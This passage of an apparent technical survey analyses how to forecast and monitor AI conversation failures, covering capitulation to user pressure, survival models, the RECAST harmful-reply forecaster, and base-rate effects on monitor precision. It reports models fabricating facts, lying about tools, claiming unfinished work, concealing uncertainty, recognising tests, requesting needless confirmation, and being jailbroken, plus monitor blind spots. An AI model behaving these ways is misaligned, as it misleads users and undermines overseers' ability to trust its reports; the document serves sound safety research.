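These failures leave time for a warning, but the obvious warning signs are unreliable. Tang and colleagues counted "soft caves", replies that mostly side with the user and omit the correct position without asserting the false one, like turn 7 of the boiling-water conversation. Across the four models in the table, soft caves occurred in 86 of the 328 runs that collapsed and 53 of the 72 that held. Flagging every run with a soft cave would have had a precision of 62%. Flagging runs at random would have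 done better, because 82% of all runs collapsed. This is probably mainly because runs that hold last all 25 turns and so have more chances to contain a soft cave. A soft cave could still raise the risk over the next few turns, but testing that requires comparing runs that have reached the same turn.

The user's messages may also help forecast a failure. The model's position weakened after 44% of emotional appeals, compared with 20% to 26% for the other kinds of pressure. When the user held a false factual belief and appealed to pity, the figure was 80%. The simulated user chose each tactic after reading the model's previous reply, so some of the difference may be due to when the user chose to appeal to emotion.

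Strong evidence of failure tends to come late in other kinds of conversation too. In *When Evidence is Sparse*, Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026) had three language models rate each turn of failed runs in customer support, appointment booking, charity fundraising, tool use and planning. The models rated only 5% to 11% of turns as highly relevant to the failure, and the first such turn came on average 59% to 84% of the way through. In a ten-turn conversation, that would leave roughly two to four turns before the end. These were mostly failures to complete a task, so the timing may differ for capitulation.

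Some failures happen within a single reply, which leaves no lead time. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models stored notes about a user's beliefs and then asked a neutral question. The median failure rate across 18 models was 97%, on cases selected because they provoke sycophancy.

### From outcomes to probabilities

The simplest way to train a forecaster is to cut each past conversation after every turn and label each piece with the final outcome. *TRACER* (2026) does this for conversations in which a user wants to complete a task. This method would label turn 1 of the boiling-water conversation "failure" even though nothing had gone wrong yet. The label is valid for predicting whether the conversation will eventually fail, but it doesn't distinguish a failure one turn away from one eight turns away.

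Baidya and colleagues combined this kind of forecaster with a second score based on the turns that seemed to contribute most to past failures. The second score rose later than the simple forecaster's, but its best accuracy was higher. Combining the two raised the best accuracy from 69.5% to 81.3% in customer support, but only from 64.7% to 67.6% in fundraising, where the margins of error were wide.

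Survival analysis, a set of methods that medical researchers use to study how long patients live, takes the timing into account. Let T be the turn at which the failure occurs. The hazard is the probability that a conversation fails at turn t, given that it has not failed before:

h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t)

The survival function is the probability that a conversation gets past turn t without failing. To do so, it has to get through every turn up to that point:

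S(t) = P(T > t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

Suppose a researcher follows 100 conversations for up to five turns:

| Turn | Still going, no failure yet | Fail at this turn | Stop without failing | h(t) | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4 | 16 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 80 | 8 | 12 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 60 | 12 | 8 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 20 | 4 | 16 | 0.20 | 0.41 |

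Only 38 conversations fail, but 46 users leave before turn 5, and some of their conversations would have failed if they had stayed. These conversations are censored, meaning that they had not failed when the user left, but whether they would have failed later is unknown. Survival analysis, which counts each conversation only for the turns it lasted, gives an estimate that 59% would fail within five turns if nobody left early. The estimate assumes that users who left faced the same risk as those who stayed. It would be too low if, for example, the most insistent users tended to leave first.

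For a monitor, the useful quantity is the risk over the next few turns. With a two-turn window, it is

R(t) = 1 − S(t+2) / S(t)

For a conversation that has got through turn 2, the risk of failing at turn 3 or 4 is 1 − 0.52/0.86, or about 0.40. In this example every conversation has the same risk at a given turn, but a real monitor would adjust the hazard based on what the user and the model have said.

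The hazard can fall even when conversations are not becoming safer. Across the four models in the SPINE table, 42% of runs collapsed in the first five turns, including 19 runs in which the model was wrong from the start. Of the runs that remained at each stage, 47% collapsed in turns 6–10, 23% in turns 11–15, and 13–14% in each of the last two blocks. The simulated user kept pushing throughout, but the runs most likely to collapse had already done so. Three quarters of the runs that survived turn 10 came from the two most resistant models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.

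The Brier score measures forecast error as the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Perfect forecasts score 0, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

Chance limits how low the Brier score can go. Pulipaka and colleagues ran 100 of the FIGS sycophancy scenarios three times with each of three models, and only 49% to 62% of the scenarios got the same verdict all three times. If a scenario fails with probability p, three runs agree with probability 1 − 3p(1 − p), so the average value of p(1 − p) must have been about 0.13 to 0.17. A forecast made before the conversation starts, using each scenario's exact p, would have that Brier score. Forecasting the model's overall failure rate for every scenario would score 0.22 to 0.25, so even using the exact p improves the score only moderately. Forecasts can improve once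 the conversation is under way.

### A survival model for capitulation

*Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) is the most direct test of this approach. It is an earlier study by the Carnegie Mellon researchers who compared models' reasoning with their answers, and it covers 36,951 turns from nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. The researchers started from 700 questions in 39 subjects and kept only the conversations in which the model's first answer was correct. The user then pushed back up to eight times, using eight kinds of pressure. Four were the doubt, emotional appeals, claims of expertise and wrong suggestions already mentioned. In the other four, the user disagreed outright, insulted the reply, claimed that most people disagree, or pretended that the model had already agreed with the wrong answer.

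The failure was the first incorrect answer, and conversations with no failure after eight rounds were censored.

The main inputs to the forecast were three measures of drift. The researchers turned each user message into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated 1 minus the cosine similarity between consecutive messages. This value is near 0 when two messages mean almost the same thing and grows as their meanings diverge. Cumulative drift is the sum of these values so far, and the third measure compares each new message with the whole preceding conversation. The other inputs were message length, subject, difficulty and the identity of the model.

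The researchers compared three kinds of survival model. In a Cox model, each input multiplies the hazard by a constant factor at every turn. In an accelerated failure time (AFT) model, each input stretches or shrinks the time until failure. A random survival forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. The researchers measured discrimination with the C-index, the share of comparable pairs of conversations in which the one that failed earlier had the higher predicted risk. A C-index of 0.5 is no better than chance.

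| Survival model | C-index | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Cox (two versions) | 0.861–0.868 | 0.343–0.344 |
| AFT (six versions) | 0.869–0.874 | 0.175–0.187 |
| Random survival forest | 0.845 | 0.190 |

All the models ranked conversations well, and the AFT models had much lower Brier scores than the Cox models. A sharp change between consecutive messages was associated with earlier failure. Surprisingly, high cumulative drift was associated with later failure, and the researchers called it protective.

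They then turned an AFT model into a monitor that raised an alert when the risk over the next two rounds crossed a threshold set on the training data. They compared it with a simpler monitor that raised an alert when drift crossed a threshold.

| | AFT monitor | Drift threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Alert before failure, 88 failing conversations | 76% | 62% |
| Any alert, 52 surviving conversations | 19% | 32% |
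| Average round of first alert, failing conversations | 3.3 | 3.9 |

The AFT monitor's median lead time was two turns, and the mean was 2.3. Mean lead time covers only the failures that a monitor catches, a convention that Kim and colleagues also use for arguments between people. Counting each missed failure as zero turns of warning would lower the mean to about 1.75. But some false alarms may only have been early, because the test stopped after eight rounds and the SPINE runs show that models can give in much later.

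### Would that monitor work in real time?

The main doubt is whether the AFT scores depend on information a live monitor would not yet have. The AFT model uses a single set of inputs for each conversation, including summaries of the conversation's drift. If those summaries cover the whole conversation, the score at round 3 depends on messages the user has not yet sent. Li and colleagues say that the risk updates as the conversation continues, but not that they recalculated the summaries at each round from only the messages sent so far. A fair evaluation would have to recalculate them this way in both training and testing.

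If the inputs stay fixed, only the round number can change the score within a conversation. One of the AFT models uses the Weibull survival function, S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ). With the illustrative values λ = 6 and k = 2, the risk of failure over the next two rounds rises from 0.28 after round 2 to 0.49 after round 5, whatever the user and the AI say. A score like this could rank conversations well without responding when the AI weakens or recovers.

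The protective effect of cumulative drift could also be an artefact. Cumulative drift never decreases, so longer conversations tend to have more of it. Suppose every new message differs from the last by 0.5. A conversation that fails at round 3 will have accumulated 1.0, while one that lasts all eight rounds will have accumulated 3.5. An AFT model fitted to these totals would associate high cumulative drift with long survival, even if drift had no effect. Epidemiologists call this error immortal time bias, in which a treatment can appear to prolong life because patients have to live long enough to receive it.

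Li and colleagues argue that the effect is real because it also appears in the Cox model, which takes inputs round by round. That model compares conversations at the same round, which removes the simple effect of length. But conversations that have survived several sharp changes are more likely to involve a resistant model or an easy question, and the inputs capture those differences only roughly. Both survival models use the same conversations, so their agreement cannot rule out selection.

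The study's description of its high-risk group is also confusing. The study defines this group as the quarter of conversations with the highest cumulative drift and reports a median survival of 4.2 rounds, compared with at least 7.8 for the low-risk group. If cumulative drift were protective, the high-risk group should have survived longer. Its median also varies from 4.1 to 4.6 rounds between survival models, although grouping by drift alone would select the same conversations each time and so give the same median. The researchers may have grouped conversations by predicted risk instead. That would resolve the contradiction, but the groups would then provide no separate evidence about drift.

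The claim that the AFT models are well calibrated also needs a direct check, because their Brier scores improve implausibly between rounds 4 and 8. The main Weibull model scored 0.267 at round 4, worse than always predicting 50%, and 0.027 at round 8. One of the other AFT models scored 0.000 at round 8, which requires near-certain and correct predictions of which conversations had failed and which had survived. That is implausible for a model that did no better at round 4 than always predicting 50%. The calculation may have left out the surviving conversations, in which case predicting failure by round 8 for every conversation would always be right.

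The C-index of 0.874 may also overstate how well the forecast would work for an operator. Some of the nine models give in more easily than others, and the forecast includes the model's identity, so part of the ranking may reflect differences between models. Those differences wouldn't help an operator who monitors a single model. The drift measure may not carry over to ordinary traffic either. The user's messages come from eight fixed templates, so the distance between two messages depends mostly on which templates they use and in what order. Real users write their own messages, and a sharp change may only mean a new topic.

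The researchers tested the monitor on only 140 conversations. At eight or nine turns per conversation, the dataset's 36,951 turns would come from more than 4,000 conversations, so the fifth held out for testing should have contained over 800. The researchers don't explain the difference, but 140 is a fifth of the 700 questions, which suggests that they tested the monitor on only one conversation per question. With so few cases, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 84%, and the false-positive rate from 11% to 32%.

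Finally, the models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the pressure was relatively weak. In the SPINE tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed within five turns in 20% of runs with fixed scripts and 50% with a user who adapted to its replies. Newer models still capitulate, but a forecaster would need new data to predict when.

### Forecasting harmful replies

*Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (Lin, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes RECAST, a system that avoids the problem of using future messages by reading only the text so far. After each turn, it forecasts whether the model will soon give a harmful reply. The failures fall into seven categories, such as privacy violations and financial crime, so they differ from capitulation on a question of fact.

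RECAST converts each turn into a list of numbers and extracts relevant information from both recent and earlier turns. It also tracks how this combined information has changed since the previous turn. It then calculates four probabilities: that the first failure will come in exactly one, two or three turns, or that none will come within three turns. The risk score is the sum of the first three, which equals 1 − S(t+3)/S(t).

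After turn 4 of one conversation about vehicle security, RECAST gave a probability of 0.898 that no failure would occur within three turns. At turn 5, the user began to connect the earlier answers, and that probability fell to 0.150, for a risk score of 0.85. RECAST gave a probability of 0.413 to a failure in two turns and 0.420 to a failure in three. The model failed at turn 7. In a matched harmless conversation on the same subject, the probability of no failure within three turns was 0.995 after turn 5. The four probabilities also indicate how soon someone has to act, which a single risk score does not.

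Overall, RECAST warned of 88.3% of failures and raised an alert in 12.3% of harmless conversations, with a mean lead time of 2.41 turns. It added about 48 milliseconds per turn, or 1.4% of the time the monitored models took to reply. Changing the threshold trades false alarms against recall and lead time:

| Threshold | Failures forecast | Harmless conversations with an alert | Mean lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
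| 0.3 | 91.8% | 18.6% | 3.32 turns |
| 0.5 | 88.3% | 12.3% | 2.41 turns |
| 0.7 | 85.7% | 9.8% | 2.07 turns |

At the lowest threshold, the mean lead time is longer than the three-turn window, so some alerts must have come more than three turns before the failure. The evaluation counts these alerts as successes, even though they were wrong as forecasts of failure within three turns. A monitor can therefore do well on this kind of early-warning test even if its probabilities are too high in the early turns.

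Results also varied widely around the averages, depending on the conversation's topic and length. The false-positive rate was 2.4% for misinformation and hate but 24.6% for privacy. In conversations of three turns or fewer, RECAST forecast 79.4% of failures with a false-positive rate of 5.3%. In those of eight turns or more, it forecast 93.2%, but with a false-positive rate of 19.3%. Longer conversations contain more evidence and also more opportunities for a false alarm.

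A standard neural network of the same size, trained on the same data, forecast 87.4% of failures with a false-positive rate of 17.9%. RECAST's more elaborate design therefore mainly reduced false alarms. Most of its ability to forecast failures seems to come from training on whole conversations in which the failure turn was known.

That training data consists of 10,000 artificial conversations, half of them harmful. Lin and colleagues used language models to lengthen the conversations and to rewrite harmful ones into harmless counterparts. Matching the topics makes the test harder, because sensitive words alone don't show which conversations are harmful. But the rewriting may introduce other clues. For example, in the harmless vehicle-security conversation, the model repeatedly refuses dangerous requests, which rarely happens in ordinary conversations. Precision would also be much lower in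 real traffic, where far fewer than half of conversations are harmful.

RECAST's probabilities also depend on its training data. Its main training objective rewards it for giving a high probability to the correct outcome, which encourages accurate probabilities on similar data. Three additional objectives push scores up as a failure approaches, keep conversations in a consistent order of risk, and hold scores down in harmless conversations. These may improve the alerts but distort the probabilities. Lin and colleagues report how much probability RECAST gave to the correct outcomes, but not whether 40% of the turns with a score of 0.40 were followed by a failure within three turns.

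### Acting on a forecast

The tests of the AFT monitor and the main tests of RECAST replay finished conversations and check whether an alert came before the failure. They cannot show whether the operator could have prevented the failure by intervening at that point, or how much harm an unnecessary intervention would have caused.

Lin and colleagues also ran four automated attack methods against three models and ended each conversation as soon as RECAST raised an alert. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 71.5% to 45.9%, a reduction of about a third. If RECAST had warned of 88.3% of these failures in time, ending the conversations should have prevented about that share. Unfamiliar attacks explain only part of the gap, because the reduction was only 41% for the two methods RECAST was trained on, compared with 32% for the other two. The retrospective result therefore greatly overstated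 how many failures the monitor could prevent.

Ending the conversation is a drastic response to a user who may only be mistaken about boiling water. A gentler option is to add an instruction telling the model to put accuracy first. In the FIGS tests, such an instruction reduced GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy failures from 27.4% to 3.1%, but its failures to acknowledge or respect what the user had shared rose from 0.9% to 15.5%. Adding the instruction only after an alert might limit that increase. However, the researchers included it from the start of every conversation, so the tests don't show whether it would still work once the model had begun to give in to the user.

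An operator could measure the benefit of intervening by doing so on a randomly chosen half of the alerts and comparing how often the conversations in each half later fail. Without a comparison group, a successful intervention looks the same as a false alarm, because in both cases an alert occurs and no failure follows.

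## How rare failures are and what that does to an alert

Most tests of monitors use sets of conversations in which failures are common. Li and colleagues, for example, tested their AFT monitor on 140 conversations, of which 88 (63%) ended in a failure. In ordinary traffic, most kinds of failure that AI companies have measured occur in well under 1% of replies or conversations. A monitor whose alerts are mostly right in a test can therefore produce almost nothing but false alarms once deployed.

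### From error rates to precision

The AFT monitor, which raises an alert when the forecast risk over the next two rounds is high, had a recall of 76% and a false-positive rate of 19%. Suppose an operator runs it on 100,000 conversations, of which 1,000 fail. It raises an alert in 760 of those 1,000, but also in 18,810 of the 99,000 that do not fail. Only 760 of its 19,570 alerts are true, a precision of 3.9%.

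The same calculation works for any monitor. Let π be the base rate, R the recall and F the false-positive rate. True alerts make up a share Rπ of all conversations and false alarms a share F(1 − π), so

precision = Rπ / (Rπ + F(1 − π))

This is Bayes' rule applied to alerts. For the AFT monitor it gives:

| Share of conversations that fail | True alerts per 100,000 conversations | False alarms per 100,000 conversations | Precision |
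|---|---|---|---|
| 63%, as in the test | 47,880 | 7,030 | 87% |
| 1% | 760 | 18,810 | 3.9% |
| 0.1% | 76 | 18,981 | 0.4% |

The rule is easier to use with odds. An alert multiplies the odds of failure by R/F, which is 4 for this monitor. If one conversation in 1,000 fails, the odds are 1 to 999 before the alert and 4 to 999 after it. For half the alerts to be true, R/F would have to be 999. With a recall of 76%, that requires a false-positive rate of 0.076%, 1/250 of the monitor's current rate. Better recall would hardly help, since catching every failure would raise precision only from 0.40% to 0.52%.

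An alert with low precision can still be worth having if the next step takes little time or compute. In a cascade, failures are more common among the cases that reach the more compute-intensive scorer. If 1% of conversations fail and each of two monitors multiplies the odds of failure by 4, precision rises from 3.9% after the first alert to 14% after the second. This assumes the monitors' errors are unrelated, which is optimistic if the same angry messages trigger both.

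All these figures also assume that recall and the false-positive rate stay the same when the base rate changes, which is doubtful here. The 52 surviving conversations in the test had all been through eight rounds of pushback, whereas someone asking for a recipe rarely pushes back. A monitor that reacts to pressure should raise fewer false alarms on ordinary traffic than on those 52, so 0.4% may be too pessimistic. The operator has to measure the false-positive rate on the traffic the monitor will run on.

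The result also depends on whether the operator counts alerts or conversations. The AFT monitor averaged 1.4 alerts per failing conversation and 0.5 per surviving one. If 1% of conversations failed and a reviewer handled each alert separately, 2.8% of the alerts would come from failing conversations.

### Failure rates per turn in ChatGPT

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports how often OpenAI's models fail in real ChatGPT conversations and tests a way to forecast those rates before a release. The researchers made their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at its measured rates, and tested the method on earlier releases in retrospect. To simulate the release of a new model, they pick user messages at random from the previous model's traffic, keep each conversation through the chosen message, and have the new model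 write the next reply. The forecast is the share of these replies that graders mark as failures. After the release, the researchers measure the real rate by running the same graders on the new model's traffic.

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 are with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in their "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. GPT-5 Thinking followed written instructions to label only the final reply in each conversation for each of 20 categories of failure, so failures are counted per turn. The sample leaves out business customers, developers who use the models through the API, conversations with attached files and users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

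These are the rates per 100,000 turns for the categories closest to deception and manipulation, with three others for comparison:

| Failure | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Claiming to have finished work it had not | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
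| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Reinforcing delusional beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |

About one in 310 of GPT-5.4's replies contained a fabricated fact, which is a claim the model presents as true although its reasoning indicates otherwise. The true rate may be higher because the grader relies on that reasoning to detect fabrications. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search.

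None of the 20 categories is capitulation. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that sycophancy, which is broader, was 69% less prevalent in early live tests of the main GPT-5 model than in GPT-4o for free users, and 75% less prevalent for paying users. But it does not give GPT-4o's prevalence, and without a base rate we cannot use Bayes' rule to calculate a monitor's precision from its error rates.

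Failure rates in tests are no substitute for rates in real traffic. GPT-5.4 produced harassing content 21% of the time on OpenAI's set of deliberately difficult prompts, more than 300 times the rate of 0.063% of replies in real traffic. Models can also often recognise a test. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort its own transcripts into tests and real conversations, it labelled 99–100% of the transcripts from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real traffic.

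The rates also change between releases. Hateful content went from 11.4 per 100,000 turns in GPT-5 to 38.0, 17.8 and 39.0 in the three later models. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, lying about tools became three times as common and needless requests for confirmation fell by more than half. If the same monitor had been used on both models, with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, its precision would have risen from 34% to 62% for lying about tools and fallen from 26% to 12% for needless confirmation.

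For the typical category, the failure rate varied more from week to week under one model than it changed from one model to the next. Updates to the models' standing instructions and changes in what people ask probably account for some of this variation. The largest shifts, however, came with new models.

### Forecasting the rates before release

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's summary of the study, reports that forecast rates were off by a median factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically be forecast as about 15 or 7. When a rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time.

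For GPT-5.4, however, simulation did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. It was closer on eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only three of the nine that changed less. Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts and scoring rule in advance, then revised the forecasts after the release but before they looked at the results. They also found that they had registered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. They corrected this error, which had made their method look better than it was.

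The forecast was furthest off for calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as predicted. An operator relying on the forecast would have expected the monitor with 80% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate to have a precision of 1.3%, and might have decided that its alerts were not worth reviewing. The actual precision would have been 22%.

To find the cause of such errors, the researchers also ran GPT-5.4 in simulation on its own traffic. The largest errors remained, so most of the error came from the simulation, which did not reproduce the live system's software and tools closely enough. If it had, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because software is easier to fix than a change in how people use the model.

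Before the release, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) publicly estimated that 99.9534% of the model's replies would comply with the harassment policy, or 46.6 violations per 100,000 replies. OpenAI expected the live rate to be lower because other safeguards also operate in live use. The measured rate was 63.4 per 100,000, and a revised forecast of 36.5 was further off than the original.

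Outsiders have no access to ChatGPT's traffic, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026) repeated the exercise in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Their estimated rates were typically within a factor of about three of the real ones. The estimates were much less accurate for failures involving tools and long tasks, which were rare in chatbot use at the time. About two thirds of the conversations had no more than two user messages, so WildChat also gives little chance to observe a model that gives in at turn 9.

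The labels also depend on what the grader can read. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the models' reasoning from the grader, the average error for the misalignment categories rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. This makes sense because a confident reply looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

### Distorted beliefs in conversations with Claude

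Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, measured whole conversations instead of individual turns. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for three ways a model can leave people less able to run their own lives. It can distort their beliefs about reality, make moral judgements for them, or take over decisions that should reflect their own values.

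Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user had malicious intentions. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential for each harm as none, mild, moderate or severe. For example, the potential for distorted beliefs was severe if the model confirmed a delusion about a government plot. Where the potential was at least moderate, Opus also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as the user acting on a false belief or regretting sending a message the model had written.

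| Harm | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Distorted value judgements | between 0.01% and 0.1% | none found |
| Distorted actions | between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

Actual harm can also come from conversations with only moderate potential for harm, so the ratio of 0.048 to 0.076 (63%) is not the share of severe cases that led to harm. The figures for actual harm are probably too low, since many people who regret following a model's advice never return to say so.

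These rates cannot be compared directly with those for ChatGPT, which are measured per turn. GPT-5.4 fabricated facts in 0.32% of turns. If every conversation had ten turns, 3.2% of conversations could contain a fabrication if none had more than one, or as few as 0.32% if every turn in the affected conversations had one. A rate per user would be higher still, but Sharma and colleagues could not measure it because privacy restrictions limited them to single conversations.

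The rate depends heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms, as did about 5% of those on health and on society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of the traffic. These percentages include moderate cases, so they can't be compared with the 0.076%.

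The difference seems to arise mainly because personal conversations give Claude more opportunities to distort a user's beliefs. Claude most often risked doing so by agreeing too readily with what the user already thought, and the most common subject was another person's thoughts or feelings. A user who asks whether an ex-partner is a narcissist gives the model only one side of the story and no way to check it, whereas a programmer can test code by running it. In most of the patterns the researchers identified, the user also sought confirmation and the distortion grew over the conversation.

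Alerts from the same threshold are therefore much more likely to be true in some subjects than in others. With the AFT monitor's error rates, about 26% of alerts would be true in a subject where 8% of conversations fail, compared with less than 4% where fewer than 1% fail. A score that ignores the subject would tend to understate the risk where failures are more common and overstate it where they are rarer. The section on turning raw scores into probabilities explains how to adjust a score to a new base rate.

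User feedback would be a poor source of labels for this kind of failure, because users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential more favorably than average. Among conversations with user feedback, the share with such potential also appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, although a change in who leaves feedback could explain that.

### The GPT-5 deception monitor

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it published enough about one of its monitors to attempt the calculation in reverse. The monitor read the model's reasoning in a large set of conversations representative of real traffic and flagged about 2.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's replies as deceptive, compared with 4.8% for the older o3. On an internal dataset of deceptive and honest conversations, the monitor had 81% precision and 84% recall.

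Suppose the monitor's 81% precision and 84% recall also hold in real traffic. Of 100,000 replies, the monitor flags 2,100, of which 1,701 (81%) are deceptive and 399 are false alarms. Those 1,701 are 84% of all deceptive replies, so there are 2,025 deceptive replies in total. The other 97,975 replies are honest, and the monitor wrongly flags 399 of them, a false-positive rate of about 0.4%.

That would be a good monitor, since an alert would multiply the odds of deception by about 200. But if a later model were more honest and deceived users in only 0.1% of replies, the same monitor's alerts would be less reliable. In every 100,000 replies, it would catch 84 of the 100 deceptive ones and raise 407 false alarms, so its precision would fall to 17%.

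The weak point is the assumption that the 81% precision holds in real traffic. Precision depends on the base rate, and the system card does not give the share of deceptive conversations in the internal dataset. If half of them were deceptive, as is common in datasets built for testing, a precision of 81% and a recall of 84% would imply a false-positive rate of about 20%. At that rate, the monitor would have flagged at least a fifth of real replies, but it flagged only 2.1%.

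So if the monitor's error rates were the same on the dataset as in GPT-5's traffic, at most about 10% of the dataset can have been deceptive. If 5% was, the false-positive rate would be 1.0%, 1.3% of GPT-5's traffic would actually be deceptive, and the monitor's precision there would be only 51%. Otherwise, the honest conversations in the dataset were harder to judge than ordinary ones, and the monitor's precision on the dataset is a poor guide to its precision on real traffic. The 0.4% estimate comes from the simplest assumption, and OpenAI's figures neither confirm it nor rule it out.

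The 2.1% also includes both serious deception and minor lapses. OpenAI notes, for instance, that GPT-5 sometimes left out citations that its instructions required, often when there was nothing relevant to cite. An operator who cared only about serious deception would face a lower base rate and therefore lower precision.

Later disclosures about OpenAI's monitors give the number of alerts, which is less informative. According to SecurityBrief, a monitor of the company's internal coding agents covered tens of millions of sessions in five months and raised moderate-severity alerts in about 1,000, with none at the highest level. Even if all of them were false alarms, the false-positive rate could not have been much above one in 10,000. But the count does not show how many alerts were true, and many came from staff deliberately provoking the model, which makes true alerts more common than they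 would be in normal use. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported, but this measures recall only on failures obvious enough for someone to notice.

### When the grader makes mistakes

All these base rates come from graders that are themselves imperfect monitors. If a grader has recall R and false-positive rate F, the share of cases it labels as failures is

q = Rπ + F(1 − π)

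When failures are common, the second part hardly matters. When they are rare, it can make up nearly the whole of q. With a recall of 84% and a false-positive rate of 0.4%, the measured rates would be:

| True rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|
| 20% | 17.1% |
| 2% | 2.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.48% |
| 0.01% | 0.41% |

A tenfold fall from 0.1% to 0.01% would be almost invisible. Solving the equation for π gives the correction, which epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

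π = (q − F) / (R − F)

False alarms at a constant rate make an improvement look smaller than it was. From o3 to GPT-5, the flagged share fell from 4.8% to 2.1%, a factor of 2.3. If the false-positive rate was 0.4% for both models, true deception fell from 5.3% to 2.0%, a factor of 2.6. If the rate was 1%, true deception fell by a factor of 3.5. The same applies to OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

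The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of F, and estimating F well enough for rare failures takes a lot of labelling. Opus rated 0.076% of Claude conversations as having severe potential for distorted beliefs. If it wrongly gave that label to 0.05% of the other conversations and caught 80% of the real cases, the true rate would be 0.033%. If it wrongly labelled 0.076%, there might be no real cases. Even if human reviewers checked 1,000 harmless conversations and found that Opus had rated none of them severe, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence), about four times the rate being measured.

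The validation that Sharma and colleagues report does not show how many of the conversations Opus rated severe were actually severe. More than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of the human rating, but a grader that called every moderate case severe could also meet that standard. Moderate cases are probably much more common than severe ones, so misrating even a small share of them could inflate the severe rate. If 2% of all conversations were moderate and Opus rated one in 50 of those severe, the mistakes would account for 0.04% of conversations, more than half of the 0.076%. Missed cases have a smaller effect, because the screening step kept almost 90% of relevant conversations and correcting for the rest would raise the rate only to about 0.084%.

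The forecasting results do not show that the graders are accurate either. Williams and colleagues used the same graders for the forecast and for the measurement after release, so a grader that counted too many harmless replies as failures could inflate both numbers, and the forecast would still look accurate.

A more practical approach is to have people review a random sample of the flagged cases. This measures precision directly, and the true rate is q × precision / R. If reviewers agreed with 120 of 200 flags, real cases would make up at least 60% of 0.076%, or about 0.046%, of all conversations, subject to sampling error. Privacy can prevent such a review, as it did for Sharma and colleagues, who did not look at any user's data without permission.

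Finding the missed failures is harder because they are scattered among the 99.9% of conversations that the grader passed. Reviewers could read 3,000 of those without finding a failure, and the missed failures could still be as common as 0.1%, more than everything the grader flagged. For the similar problem of measuring very rare failures, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily where failures are likely and then correcting for the imbalance. For example, reviewers might read one in ten of the conversations that scored just below the threshold and one in 10,000 of the rest, counting each failure in the first group as ten and each in the second as 10,000. A single failure in the second group would change the estimate a great deal, so the method works well only if the score already ranks most failures near the top.

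## Turning raw scores into probabilities

Recalibration turns raw scores into probabilities. An operator compares the scores with what happened in labelled turns, then fits a function that replaces each score with a more accurate one. These turns must be separate from the monitor's training data, because monitors usually do better on data they were trained on.

### The reliability diagram and expected calibration error

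A reliability diagram groups cases with similar scores and plots each group's average score against the share of its cases in which the event occurred. If the scores are calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean the scores are too high.

The numbers below come from *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), in which a model gave its probability of solving each of 87 open conjectures in geometry and solved nine.

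| Stated probability | Conjectures | Average stated probability | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

All five points would lie far below the diagonal. The ranking was still useful, with an AUROC of 0.714.

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number by averaging the gaps, weighted by the size of each group:

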